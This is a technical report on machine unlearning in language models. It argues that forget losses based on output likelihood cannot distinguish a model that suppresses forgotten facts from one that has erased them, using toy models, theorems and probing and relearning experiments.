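# Why output-likelihood forget losses cannot tell suppression from erasure

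## What do forget losses measure, and what would count as erasure?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen parts of its training data no longer influence it. People ask for their personal data to be deleted from large language models, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation support these requests. Publishers object to models that reproduce their books, and developers worry about models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted text would remove its influence, but this is far too expensive to do for every request. Most methods therefore briefly fine-tune the finished model on an objective meant to remove that influence.

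The *forget set* is the text whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is text on which the model should keep performing as before. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a widely used benchmark, *TOFU*, with both sets. They invented 200 authors, fine-tuned a model on 20 questions and answers about each, and set the task of removing what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. One question is which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in (English). Since she does not exist, a model could have learned about her only from the fine-tuning data.

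An unlearning objective is usually the sum of a *forget loss*, computed on the forget set, and a retain loss, computed on the retain set. This report is about one large class of forget losses, which it calls *output-likelihood forget losses*. These depend on the model only through the probabilities it gives to tokens.

### From hidden activations to the likelihood of a text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every position each layer produces a long vector of numbers, the hidden activations. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector h by a matrix W, the unembedding matrix, and gets one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers, z = Wh, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token:

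p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only differences between logits matter here, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the answer so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

log p(y|x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x and the earlier tokens of y)

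Log-likelihoods computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.72. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The answer has a probability of 0.66 and a log-likelihood of −0.42 nats. If one token's probability falls to 0.001, the answer's probability falls to about 0.0007 and its log-likelihood to −7.2 nats. Ordinary training minimises the negative of the log-likelihood, and the forget losses below all start from the same quantity.

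### Suppression and erasure

The usual standard for unlearning is the *retrained reference*, a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. Some papers call it the oracle. It still gives the forgotten answers some probability, since a model trained without any text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa can still predict that she writes in English. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that on the ten-author version of TOFU, the retrained reference gives the forget-set answers an average probability of about 0.15 after correcting for answer length, compared with 0.99 for the model before unlearning.

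*Erasure* means that the model has lost what it learned from the forget set, so it can recover the material no more easily than the retrained reference can. *Suppression* means that the model no longer gives the answer, but its weights still hold what it learned and someone can recover it. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning requires erasure, but whether a model has erased or only suppressed the material is a factual question. Maini and colleagues raise the case of a model that always declines to answer questions about a person. Its refusals don't show whether the model still holds the information.

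Rounding a model's weights can reveal suppression. Companies often round weights to 4 bits to compress a model before deployment. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this to models that had unlearned a set of BBC News articles. One of them, unlearned with negative preference optimization (explained below) plus a retain loss, scored 0.3 for verbatim reproduction of the articles at full precision and 33.2 after rounding. Fan and colleagues report 20.75 for the retrained reference on the same benchmark and base model. Rounding adds no information about news articles, so whatever came back beyond the reference level was presumably in the weights all along.

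Two tests look for such remains more systematically. One uses a *probe*, a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict a fact from another model's hidden activations. The experimenter records the unlearned model's activations as it processes questions with known answers, trains the probe on some of these recordings and tests it on the rest. If the probe is more accurate than one trained and tested the same way on the retrained reference, this suggests that the fact is still present.

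In a *relearning test*, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model, typically on a fraction of the forget set, and track how fast the forgotten knowledge returns. Fan and colleagues, for instance, used a fifth of a TOFU forget set for three passes. The result should again be compared with the retrained reference after the same fine-tuning, because any model learns something from training on the material.

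### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The oldest of these losses for language models reverses ordinary training. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, took passages of 200 tokens that GPT-Neo models could reproduce from their training data, and climbed the training loss on them instead of descending it. As a quantity to minimise, averaged over the forget set, gradient ascent is

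L_GA = log p(y|x)

Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once two scores had dropped to the average for text the model had never seen. One was the share of positions at which the model ranked the true next token highest. The other was the overlap, in runs of ten tokens, between the model's continuation and the real passage. Jang and colleagues wanted to stop people from extracting private text by prompting, so scores based only on outputs suited their purpose, but these scores don't measure what the weights contain.

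L_GA has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the loss by another 13.8 nats, though nobody would notice the difference in use. The gradient also doesn't fade as the answer becomes less likely, because the derivative of log p_k with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p_k, which approaches its maximum of 1 as p_k approaches 0. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, make the same point by writing the gradient of log p as (1/p) times the gradient of p, which gives the most weight to tokens that are already improbable. In their runs on Llama-2-7B, the influence of the unembedding layer stayed large to the end, and they suspect that this layer was rescaling its outputs to lower the loss further.

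In practice, the model's performance on everything else quickly drops to zero, and it starts producing gibberish. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight λ:

L_GD = log p(y_f|x_f) − λ log p(y_r|x_r)

Here f marks forget text and r marks retain text. The second term, which is never negative, discourages damage to other abilities. The loss still has no lower bound, because the first term can decrease without limit.

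### Preferring "I don't know"

Another approach trains the model to output a different response in place of the answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. For unlearning, the true answer is the rejected response, and "I don't know", or a variant of it, is the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues used this as a baseline, and *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes the same pairing.

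Let p be the current probability of the true answer and p_ref its probability under the model as it stood before unlearning. (The literature calls that starting model the "reference model". It is not the retrained reference.) Write r = p/p_ref, and let s be the corresponding ratio for the refusal. The loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) log σ(β log s − β log r) = (1/β) log(1 + (r/s)^β)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1.

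The loss depends only on the ratio r/s, so it can fall sharply even when the true answer remains likely. If the probability of the refusal rises from 10^(−12) to 10^(−2) while the true answer stays almost as likely as before, then with β = 0.1 the loss drops from 6.9 to about 0.95, although the model would still give the true answer nearly every time. Further training would normally make the answer less likely too, but a low loss is weak evidence even about the answer's probability.

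### Negative preference optimization and SimNPO

Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimization (NPO) from DPO by leaving out the preferred response. The ratio s disappears, they double the scale, and what remains is

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

Its gradient takes a few lines. Set u = log(p/p_ref), so that the loss becomes (2/β) log(1 + e^(βu)). The derivative with respect to u is 2e^(βu) / (1 + e^(βu)). Since p_ref is a fixed number, u changes with the model's weights exactly as log p does. Putting p and p_ref back in gives

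∇L_NPO = [2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)] ∇log p

The bracket is a weight on the gradient-ascent step. Unlearning starts with p = p_ref, where the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. The weight falls towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, and it falls faster when β is larger. After the answer's log-probability drops by 10 nats, the weight is still 0.54 when β = 0.1 but below 0.0001 when β = 1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

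The loss also has a floor of 0, which it approaches from a starting value of (2/β) log 2 as p goes to 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. The practical argument for NPO is therefore stability, since it damages the model more slowly.

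Fan and colleagues objected to the role of the starting model. Because every example begins with a weight of 1, NPO behaves like gradient ascent early on, when much of the damage happens, and it spends effort on examples that were easy to forget anyway. Their variant, SimNPO, drops p_ref and divides the log-likelihood by the answer's length |y| in tokens:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log p − γ)

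They normally set the margin γ to 0, which makes the loss (2/β) log(1 + p^(β/|y|)) and its gradient

∇L_SimNPO = (1/|y|) [2p^(β/|y|) / (1 + p^(β/|y|))] ∇log p

The weight can never exceed 1/|y|, so the loss pushes less strongly on long answers. Like NPO, the loss has a lower bound of 0. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), dropping p_ref means that nothing in the forget loss limits drift from the original model. The paper reports a marked loss of general performance in its experiments, even with a retain term. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to claims from scientific papers.

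### What these losses have in common

For a given example and set of model weights, the loss gradients for gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all point in the direction of ∇log p and differ only in size. DPO adds a second direction, which raises the probability of the refusal. The retain term in gradient difference is also a log-likelihood, but on other text.

Every quantity in these objectives is therefore a probability that the model gives to some text, or a constant fixed beforehand. No term refers to hidden activations or to weights. If two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, give the same probabilities to the forget answers, the retain text and the refusals, then

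L(θ₁) = L(θ₂)

however different the two models are inside.

Training still changes the model's internals, because the gradient runs backwards from the logits through every layer and can alter any weight that affects the answer. But the loss contributes only the first factor of that gradient, the derivative with respect to the logits, which depends on output probabilities and constants. The other factors depend on the architecture and the current weights. Weight decay, a routine optimiser setting that Zhang and colleagues set to 0.01, also shrinks the weights a little at each step, but it does so without regard to which weights hold forget-set material.

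Losses that replace the target also belong to this class. Some push the model towards a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary. A standard version is −(1/V) Σ_k log p_k, which reaches its minimum, log V, when every p_k equals 1/V. Zhang and colleagues include a two-class example in their synthetic experiments, where they replace the forget labels with fair coin flips. Unlike gradient ascent, such a loss has a finite minimum, and it constrains the whole distribution instead of one answer.

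*Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the whole next-token distribution. It lowers the model's most confident logits to build a preferred distribution and raises them to build a rejected one, then trains the model towards the first and away from the second. This signal is much richer than the likelihood of a single answer, but it still depends only on output probabilities. An objective falls outside this class only if it includes a term computed from something else, such as hidden activations, which some unlearning methods use.

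## Why can a model that only blocks the answer satisfy the loss?

As the formulas above imply, two models that give the same output probabilities receive the same output-likelihood forget loss, even if one still stores the forgotten fact and the other doesn't. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it fit the same observations equally well. Here the quantity is whether the weights still store the fact, and the observations are the output probabilities.

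We still need to show that a model that stores the fact and a model that lacks it can give the same outputs. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", draws the practical consequence that lowering the likelihood of forget-set text changes the output distribution but isn't a criterion for deletion.

The loss value determines even less about a model than its outputs do, because it reduces many probabilities to one number. Suppose a forget set has two answers. A model that gives both a probability of 0.09 has the same average log-likelihood as a model that gives 0.81 to one and 0.01 to the other, since 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 × 0.01. Yet the second model will still answer one of the questions most of the time. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) found this problem in *Loss is Not Behavior*, using small networks that classify handwritten digits.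 They unlearned one class with several gradient-based methods and compared the models when their forget loss equalled that of the retrained reference. The models still differed in how often they recognised the forgotten class, and their predictions could be far from the reference's.

### A model with three numbers

Take a model that gives a certain answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the logit is

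z = w·h + b

Here h is 1 if the lower layers store the fact and 0 if they don't. The number w measures how strongly the upper layers use it, and b sets how likely the answer is for a model that doesn't know the fact. Before unlearning, w = 6, h = 1 and b = −2, so z = 4 and p = 0.982.

A suppressor lowers the answer's likelihood to the no-knowledge level by setting w = 0, which leaves the fact stored in h. An eraser reaches the same level by setting h = 0 and leaving w unchanged. Retraining without the fact would produce the same state as the eraser if the model had learned w from other facts. The NPO values below use β = 0.1.

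| Model | w | h | b | p | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6 | 1 | −2 | 0.982 | −0.02 | 13.86 |
| Suppressor | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 | 11.87 |
| Eraser | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 | 11.87 |

The difference appears when someone fine-tunes the model again. Suppose two forgotten facts, A and B, share the weight w but have separate stored values, h_A and h_B. In the suppressor, both stored values are still 1, so fine-tuning on A alone can restore w to 6, which brings both A and B back to 0.982. In the eraser, fine-tuning on A has to rebuild h_A, but h_B is still 0, so w·h_B is 0 for any w and B stays at 0.119.

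Real fine-tuning would change all the trainable numbers at once, including b. If we train on A in small gradient steps until A is back at 0.982, B reaches about 0.81 in the suppressor and 0.14 in the eraser. The small rise in the eraser comes entirely from b, not from a stored copy of B. The retrained reference would show the same rise.

There is an obvious objection to this example. Setting w to 0 would also destroy every retained fact that depends on w, and a retain loss would penalise that. But a more selective suppressor gets around the penalty. Let g be 1 when the question concerns the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let the model compute

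z = w·h + b − v·g

With w = 6, h = 1 and v = 6, a forgotten fact has a logit of −2 and a retained one a logit of 4. The eraser gives the same outputs as the blocking model on both sets, so the two models have equal forget losses and equal retain losses. A retain term therefore rules out a crude block, but not one that first recognises the topic. In the blocking model, fine-tuning on A can restore B by lowering v.

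### Directions that the output layer ignores

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) proved a more general version for classifiers with a linear output layer. Such a classifier turns an input x into a hidden vector h(x), then multiplies it by a matrix W to get its outputs, Wh(x). The kernel of W is the set of vectors that W maps to zero. It is non-trivial if it contains a nonzero vector.

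The proof takes a non-zero vector k from the kernel and adds it to the retrained reference's hidden vectors, but only on the forget set:

h_u(x) = h_r(x) + k for forget examples, and h_u(x) = h_r(x) for retain examples

The outputs don't change, because

Wh_u(x) = Wh_r(x) + Wk = Wh_r(x)

So the constructed model matches the retrained reference on every training example, but its hidden vectors differ. Yong and colleagues add that a linear probe can detect the difference. Any vector a with a·k ≠ 0 works as the probe, because a·h shifts by the fixed amount a·k on forget examples.

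The theorem is modest because the vector k is the same for every forget example, so it marks an input as belonging to the forget set without revealing the right answer. We can encode the answer too by replacing k with c(x)k, where c(x) is a number that depends on the answer, say 1 for English and 2 for Spanish. W still maps the added vector to zero, but anyone who measures the hidden vector along k can now read off the language. This version describes a model that stores the answer but doesn't give it.

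The construction also needs a non-trivial kernel. A classifier has one whenever its hidden vector is longer than its list of classes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 512 final features, so with ten classes the kernel has at least 502 dimensions. Language models usually have more tokens than hidden dimensions. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of length 4,096, so the kernel of its unembedding matrix may contain only the zero vector. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, but this adds at most one direction in which the hidden vector can change without affecting the output.

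The argument still holds for language models because the losses constrain far less than the full list of logits. For a one-token answer, gradient ascent and NPO depend on a single probability, which puts one condition on 4,096 numbers. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives an example of what this allows. If training lowers only the answer's logit, the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they had before. A synonym with a probability of 0.06, next to an answer with 0.9, rises towards 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6, and the model now expresses the same fact in another word. The proportional split is an idealisation, because gradient ascent also changes the other tokens' logits. The derivative of log p for the answer with respect to another token's logit z_j is −p_j, so gradient ascent raises the logits of likely alternatives more than those of unlikely ones,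 and the synonym would tend to gain more than its proportional share.

A model can also hold a fact in layers before the last one. In the toy model, h sits below w, so when w is 0, no information about h reaches the output, however large the vocabulary is.

Yong and colleagues looked for such differences in real classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used seven methods to unlearn one class. For comparison, they trained ten models without that class. To probe each network, they froze it and trained a new linear output layer on all ten classes with the true labels. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes until the model recognised 90% of that class's test images.

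| Model | Forget-class accuracy | Accuracy with new output layer | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | – |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | never (0 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | – |

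All five unlearned models in the table look successful from their outputs, keeping at least about 97% accuracy on the other nine classes. But under the probe, four of them scored 25 to 38 percentage points higher than the retrained reference. On a common 0-to-1 measure of how similarly two networks arrange the forget-class images, pairs of retrained models averaged 0.80, while no unlearned model scored above 0.63.

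The relearning results are less consistent. Amnesiac never relearned the class within the allotted training, although the probe detected it well. SCRUB relearned it almost at once but ended with 0% accuracy on the retained classes, so its speed is weak evidence of what it had stored. SSD and POUR-D provide the clearest evidence because they relearned the class faster than the retrained models and kept much more of their other abilities.

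These methods also differ from the losses used on language models. SSD weakens selected weights directly, and the two POUR methods act on hidden features. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network can retain information internally that its outputs no longer reveal, but it doesn't measure how often an output-likelihood loss produces this result.

### Bounds on hidden and visible information

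Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, took up the case of language models, where W may have no useful kernel. Their theorem relaxes the requirement that the output layer ignore a direction completely. Write C for the context (the question and the answer so far), R for the last hidden vector, Z for the token that the model produces, and S for the sensitive fact, such as the correct answer. A direction v of length 1 is ε-insensitive if some number λ satisfies

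|(Wv)_i − λ| ≤ ε for every token i

Moving R one unit along v then adds λ to every logit, to within ε. Softmax cancels λ, so only the remainder, at most ε per logit, can affect the probabilities.

The theorem splits the hidden vector into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average hidden vector, μ_S is the average displacement along v when the fact is S, ζ is the scatter around μ_S, and ξ is everything in other directions. Reisizadeh and colleagues assume that ζ and ξ are independent of both C and S, and that ζ is normally distributed with variance τ².

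They measure leakage by mutual information. I(S;R) is the average amount, in nats, by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about S, and I(S;Z|C) is the further reduction from Z for someone who already knows C. The theorem has two inequalities:

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, a measure of spread that equals the variance when the distribution is normal.

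The lower bound depends on how widely different facts spread the hidden vector along v, compared with the scatter. When the spread is large and the scatter is small, the vector's position along v is very informative about the fact. The upper bound comes from replacing one fact, s, with another, s′. Apart from the shift common to all logits, each logit moves by at most ε|μ_s − μ_s′|. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is therefore at most half the square of that number. Averaging this bound over pairs of facts gives the variance.

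If μ_S is normal with variance 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden vector carries at least ½ log 10 = 1.15 nats about the fact, while the output carries at most 0.0009. Reisizadeh and colleagues stress that ε depends on the output layer and N(μ_S) on the layers below it. A model's hidden vector can therefore carry any amount of information about the fact while its output carries almost none. They supplement the theorem with probes of unlearned language models, and propose a training method, PARS, that penalises information that such probes can recover.

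The theorem has several weaknesses as a description of real models. Its lower bound is unconditional, but its upper bound is conditional on the context C. In an ordinary language model, C determines R, and Z depends only on R and the random draw of a token, so once C is known, Z adds no information about S. I(S;Z|C) is therefore 0 for every such model, even one that always gives the forgotten answer, so a small value can't be evidence of suppression.

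The noise assumption conflicts with the same fact. If C determines R, then C and S together determine ζ, so ζ can be independent of them only if it is constant, but the theorem needs it to have variance τ². One fix is to treat the set-up as a simplified model with real randomness in the hidden vector, and to stop conditioning on C. The same steps then give I(S;Z) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S), which is comparable with the lower bound. This fix requires assuming that no other direction in the hidden vector contains information about the answer.

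The theorem has another problem when the facts form a finite list, as the answers in TOFU do. Then μ_S takes finitely many values, so its entropy power is 0 and the lower bound reduces to I(S;R) ≥ 0, which is always true. This can also be repaired, because in the simplified model the position along v still depends on S whenever μ_S varies. The mutual information is therefore positive, even though the published formula doesn't establish this. With these repairs, the theorem supports the same conclusion as the toy example, in a form that suits a large vocabulary.

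### A model that never learned the fact

A more serious problem with the lower bound is that mutual information between the hidden vector and the answer can be high even in a model that never encountered the fact. A high value therefore doesn't show that the model remembers the fact.

The retrained reference has no information about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but its hidden vector for the question about which language she writes in differs from its vector for any other question. Someone with a list of the TOFU questions and answers could identify the question from the vector and look up the answer, "English". Because the vector determines the question and the question determines the answer, I(S;R) is as high as it can be, even though all the knowledge about the author is in the list.

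Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that hidden vectors do identify prompts in this way. They treated the squared distance between the final hidden vectors of two different prompts as a function of the weights. Under their assumptions, this function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of weights has zero probability of landing in it. They ruled out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero. They also showed that gradient descent doesn't carry random starting weights into the thin set, so the result holds for both trained and untrained models. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same hidden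 vector.

The proof excludes some cases, such as rounded weights or two tokens with exactly the same embedding. It also doesn't make recovery easy. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) assumes the solution is unique and treats computing it efficiently as the difficulty. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) measures how far apart the hardest-to-separate prompts are in practice.

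Linguists who use probes had already met the same problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, considered probes that look for grammar in the hidden vectors of BERT, an early language model. If every sentence has its own vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from them. Processing can't add information about a grammatical label T, and here it can't lose any either, so

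I(T; sentence) = I(T; BERT's vectors for the sentence)

A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much BERT adds to a simple baseline. For parts of speech, its vectors gave more information than fastText's word vectors, which ignore context, in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the advantage was at most 12%.

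A model that remembers differs from one that doesn't in how easily a limited procedure can extract the answer. Pimentel and colleagues called this ease of extraction and conceded that they had no rigorous definition of it. For unlearning, a workable substitute is to run the same probe on the retrained reference and compare the results. General language ability, plausible guesses based on a name, and the probe's own training should help the probe equally on both models. Only a better result on the unlearned model than on the reference suggests that the unlearned model retains something from the forget set.

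In the CIFAR-10 results, a new output layer recognised 45% of the forgotten class when added to networks that had never trained on that class. Without this baseline, SCRUB's 46% would suggest that the network had kept much of what it learned about the class. The theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues has no such baseline, so its lower bound alone can't show that a model has kept anything.

### Why the gradient doesn't rescue the loss

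The theorems and the toy example show that suppressing solutions exist, but not that training finds one. An experimenter can force suppression, for instance by freezing a model's lower layers so that unlearning can change only the layers above. In ordinary unlearning, the gradient also reaches the layers that store the fact, and one might hope that this is enough to erase it.

The toy model gives a reason for doubt. The derivative of z = w·h + b is w with respect to h, and h with respect to w. If training can adjust all three numbers, the gradient on h is six times as large as the gradient on w at w = 6 and h = 1. Small steps that stop when p reaches 0.119 end near h = 0.03 and w = 5.92, which is close to erasure. If the model instead stores the same fact as h = 6 and reads it with w = 1, it starts with the same output and loss. The same training then ends near w = 0.03 and h = 5.92, which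 is almost pure suppression.

The outcome depended on the scale at which the model happened to store the fact. The gradient is larger for numbers that strongly affect the output, and these need not be the numbers that hold the fact. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all follow the same path in this example because their gradients differ only in size. Any change that lowers the answer's probability reduces the loss, whether it happens in storage or in readout.

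More training may not help either. When w is exactly 0, the gradient on h is also 0, so the update cannot change the stored fact. If gradient ascent continues, it makes w negative. Raising h then makes the answer less likely, so each further step strengthens the stored value, which now helps suppress the answer.

NPO is less prone to continue like this because Zhang and colleagues gave it a weight that shrinks as p falls. In the toy model, at p = 0.119, the weight has fallen from 1 to 0.22 if β = 1, and to 0.89 if β = 0.1. But the weight depends only on p and the starting probability, so it shrinks by the same amount in the suppressor and the eraser. This shrinking limits damage both to the rest of the model and to a fact that the model still stores but no longer expresses.

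## Which scores better, a suppressed model or one that never learned the facts?

In the three-number example, the suppressor and the eraser had the same loss because we set both to the no-knowledge probability of 0.119. In an unlearning run with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, the loss keeps falling as the forgotten answer drops below that probability. Any model that gives the answer a lower probability than the retrained reference therefore has a lower forget loss too, whether or not its weights still contain the facts.

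*Over-suppression* means giving a forgotten answer a lower probability than the retrained reference gives it. In the NPO paper, Zhang and colleagues define the goal as a model that behaves like the retrained reference, but they also write that minimising their loss makes the probability of forget-set text "as small as possible". These goals differ because the reference still gives that text some probability.

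If models that still store the facts over-suppress them in practice, they will score better on the loss than a model that never learned them. To check this, we need models whose contents we know in advance.

### Models with known contents

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models from two small language models: GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters in 12 blocks of layers, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million in 28. The facts are the birth cities of 156 invented people, chosen from a list of twelve cities such as Paris and Cairo. Every city is a single token, so each answer has a single probability. The forget set has 48 people and the retain set has 60. The remaining 48 serve as controls, and no model learned about them.

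Kaleem trained the original model on the forget and retain people until it answered essentially every question about them correctly. To make the retrained references, Kaleem started again from the base model and trained for the same number of passes without the forget people, using three random seeds. These references named the right city for 2% to 6% of the forget questions, while random guessing among the twelve cities would be right about 8% of the time.

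Kaleem made the suppressed models by unlearning the original with NPO plus a retain term, while freezing the embeddings, the unembedding and every block below a chosen depth. Training could change only the last block or the last three in GPT-2, and only the last block or the last seven in Qwen3. Up to that depth, the hidden vectors are identical to the original model's for every input, so any facts stored in the frozen layers are still there.

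Forgetting usually damages the rest of the model somewhat, so comparing models at different stages of training would be misleading. Kaleem therefore used the earliest checkpoint that met three conditions: at most 15% accuracy on the forget set, at least 80% of the original model's accuracy on the retain set, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) at most 1.2 times the original's.

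The suppressed models met the conditions easily. GPT-2 with one trainable block qualified after 480 steps with 98% retain accuracy, and with three trainable blocks it qualified after 280 steps with 100%. Unlearning that could change all the layers had more trouble:

- NPO qualified on GPT-2 with two of three seeds. On Qwen3, Kaleem had to relax the perplexity limit to 1.35 to get all three seeds through.
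- Gradient difference never qualified on either model.
- RMU, which trains on hidden activations instead of output probabilities, failed on GPT-2 and barely qualified on Qwen3.

So the models that were certain to keep the facts were also the easiest to get through a standard output-based test of unlearning.

### Which tests separate the suppressed models from the reference?

Kaleem compared each model with the reference by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each test gives every forget person a score under each model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the tested model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the reference, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the test doesn't separate the models, 1 means the tested model always scores higher, and 0 means it always scores lower. A test with an AUROC of 0.1 therefore separates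 the models as well as one with an AUROC of 0.9.

Accuracy on the forget questions gave an AUROC of 0.55 for the suppressed GPT-2 models and 0.52 to 0.55 for the Qwen3 ones. By comparison, if one model answered correctly about 15% of the people and the other about 4%, with each person scored as right or wrong, the AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.15 − 0.04)/2 = 0.555. Checkpoint selection partly accounts for this result, because forget accuracy was one of the criteria. But paraphrased questions, which were not used in the selection, gave similar values of 0.51 to 0.58.

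Three other tests separated them. The first was a linear probe for the city, tested only on people who weren't in its training data. The second, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden vector after an earlier block, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Kaleem recorded the correct city's highest log-probability across the middle layers.

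The third was a relearning test. Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forget people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, compared with fine-tuning on people the model had never learned about. One person's birth city can't be inferred from another's, so a model without stored facts should improve little.

| Test (AUROC against the reference) | Suppressed, GPT-2 | Suppressed, Qwen3 | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
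|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last block | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The probe figures for NPO on GPT-2 cover every block Kaleem probed. When Kaleem compared the reference seeds with each other, nearly all the probe and logit-lens values fell between 0.44 and 0.56, so random variation in training doesn't explain the high values for the suppressed models. With the logit lens, the suppressed models matched the original exactly up to the frozen boundary, and the correct city disappeared only in the blocks above it.

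### Putting the probabilities into the loss

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that every unlearned model gave the right city a much lower probability than the reference did. On GPT-2, the average log-probability was −9.0 nats for the reference, −46 and −28 for the two suppressed models, and −33 and −36 for the two NPO models.

Even −9.0 is well below the −2.5 nats that a uniform guess over twelve cities would give. Presumably the reference had learned from the retain people to name one city with confidence, and for someone it was not trained on, that city is usually wrong. But nothing in its training would make it rank that person's true city below the other cities it didn't name.

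We can now calculate the NPO loss for each model. The formula needs the answer's probability under the original model, which is close to 1. On the one forget prompt for which Kaleem gives a value, the log-probability was −0.0012, so we can treat it as 0. With β = 0.1, the loss is

L_NPO = 20 log(1 + e^(0.1 log p))

| GPT-2 model | Average log p | NPO loss | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
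| Original | about 0 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| Retrained reference | −9.0 | 6.8 | 0.58 |
| Suppressed, last three blocks trained | −28 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| NPO, first seed | −33 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| NPO, second seed | −36 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Suppressed, last block trained | −46 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The model that kept eleven of its twelve blocks unchanged has the lowest loss. The model that never learned the facts has a higher loss than every model except the original. Gradient ascent gives the same ranking because its loss is the average log-probability. On Qwen3, the average log-probability was −11.4 nats for the reference and about −70 for the suppressed models, which gives NPO losses of about 5.5 and 0.02.

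These losses are calculated from the average log-probability. Because NPO is convex in log p, each model's true average loss is higher if log p varies among the 48 people. This is unlikely to change the ranking. The most suppressed GPT-2 model still answered about 15% of the forget questions correctly, but even if each of those contributed the full 13.9, they would add only 2.0 to its average.

A retain term probably wouldn't change the ranking either. If the two terms have equal weight, the suppressed model's retain loss would have to exceed the reference's by 6.6 nats per answer to cancel its advantage. A gap that large is unlikely, because Kaleem trained the suppressed model on the retain facts throughout and it still answers 98% of them correctly.

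The last column shows the effect of applying NPO to the reference itself. The first step would be 0.58 times the size of a gradient ascent step, so NPO would keep lowering the answer's probability in a model with nothing to forget. Nothing in the formula marks the reference's level, and although the weight does eventually become small, on GPT-2 this happens tens of nats below the reference.
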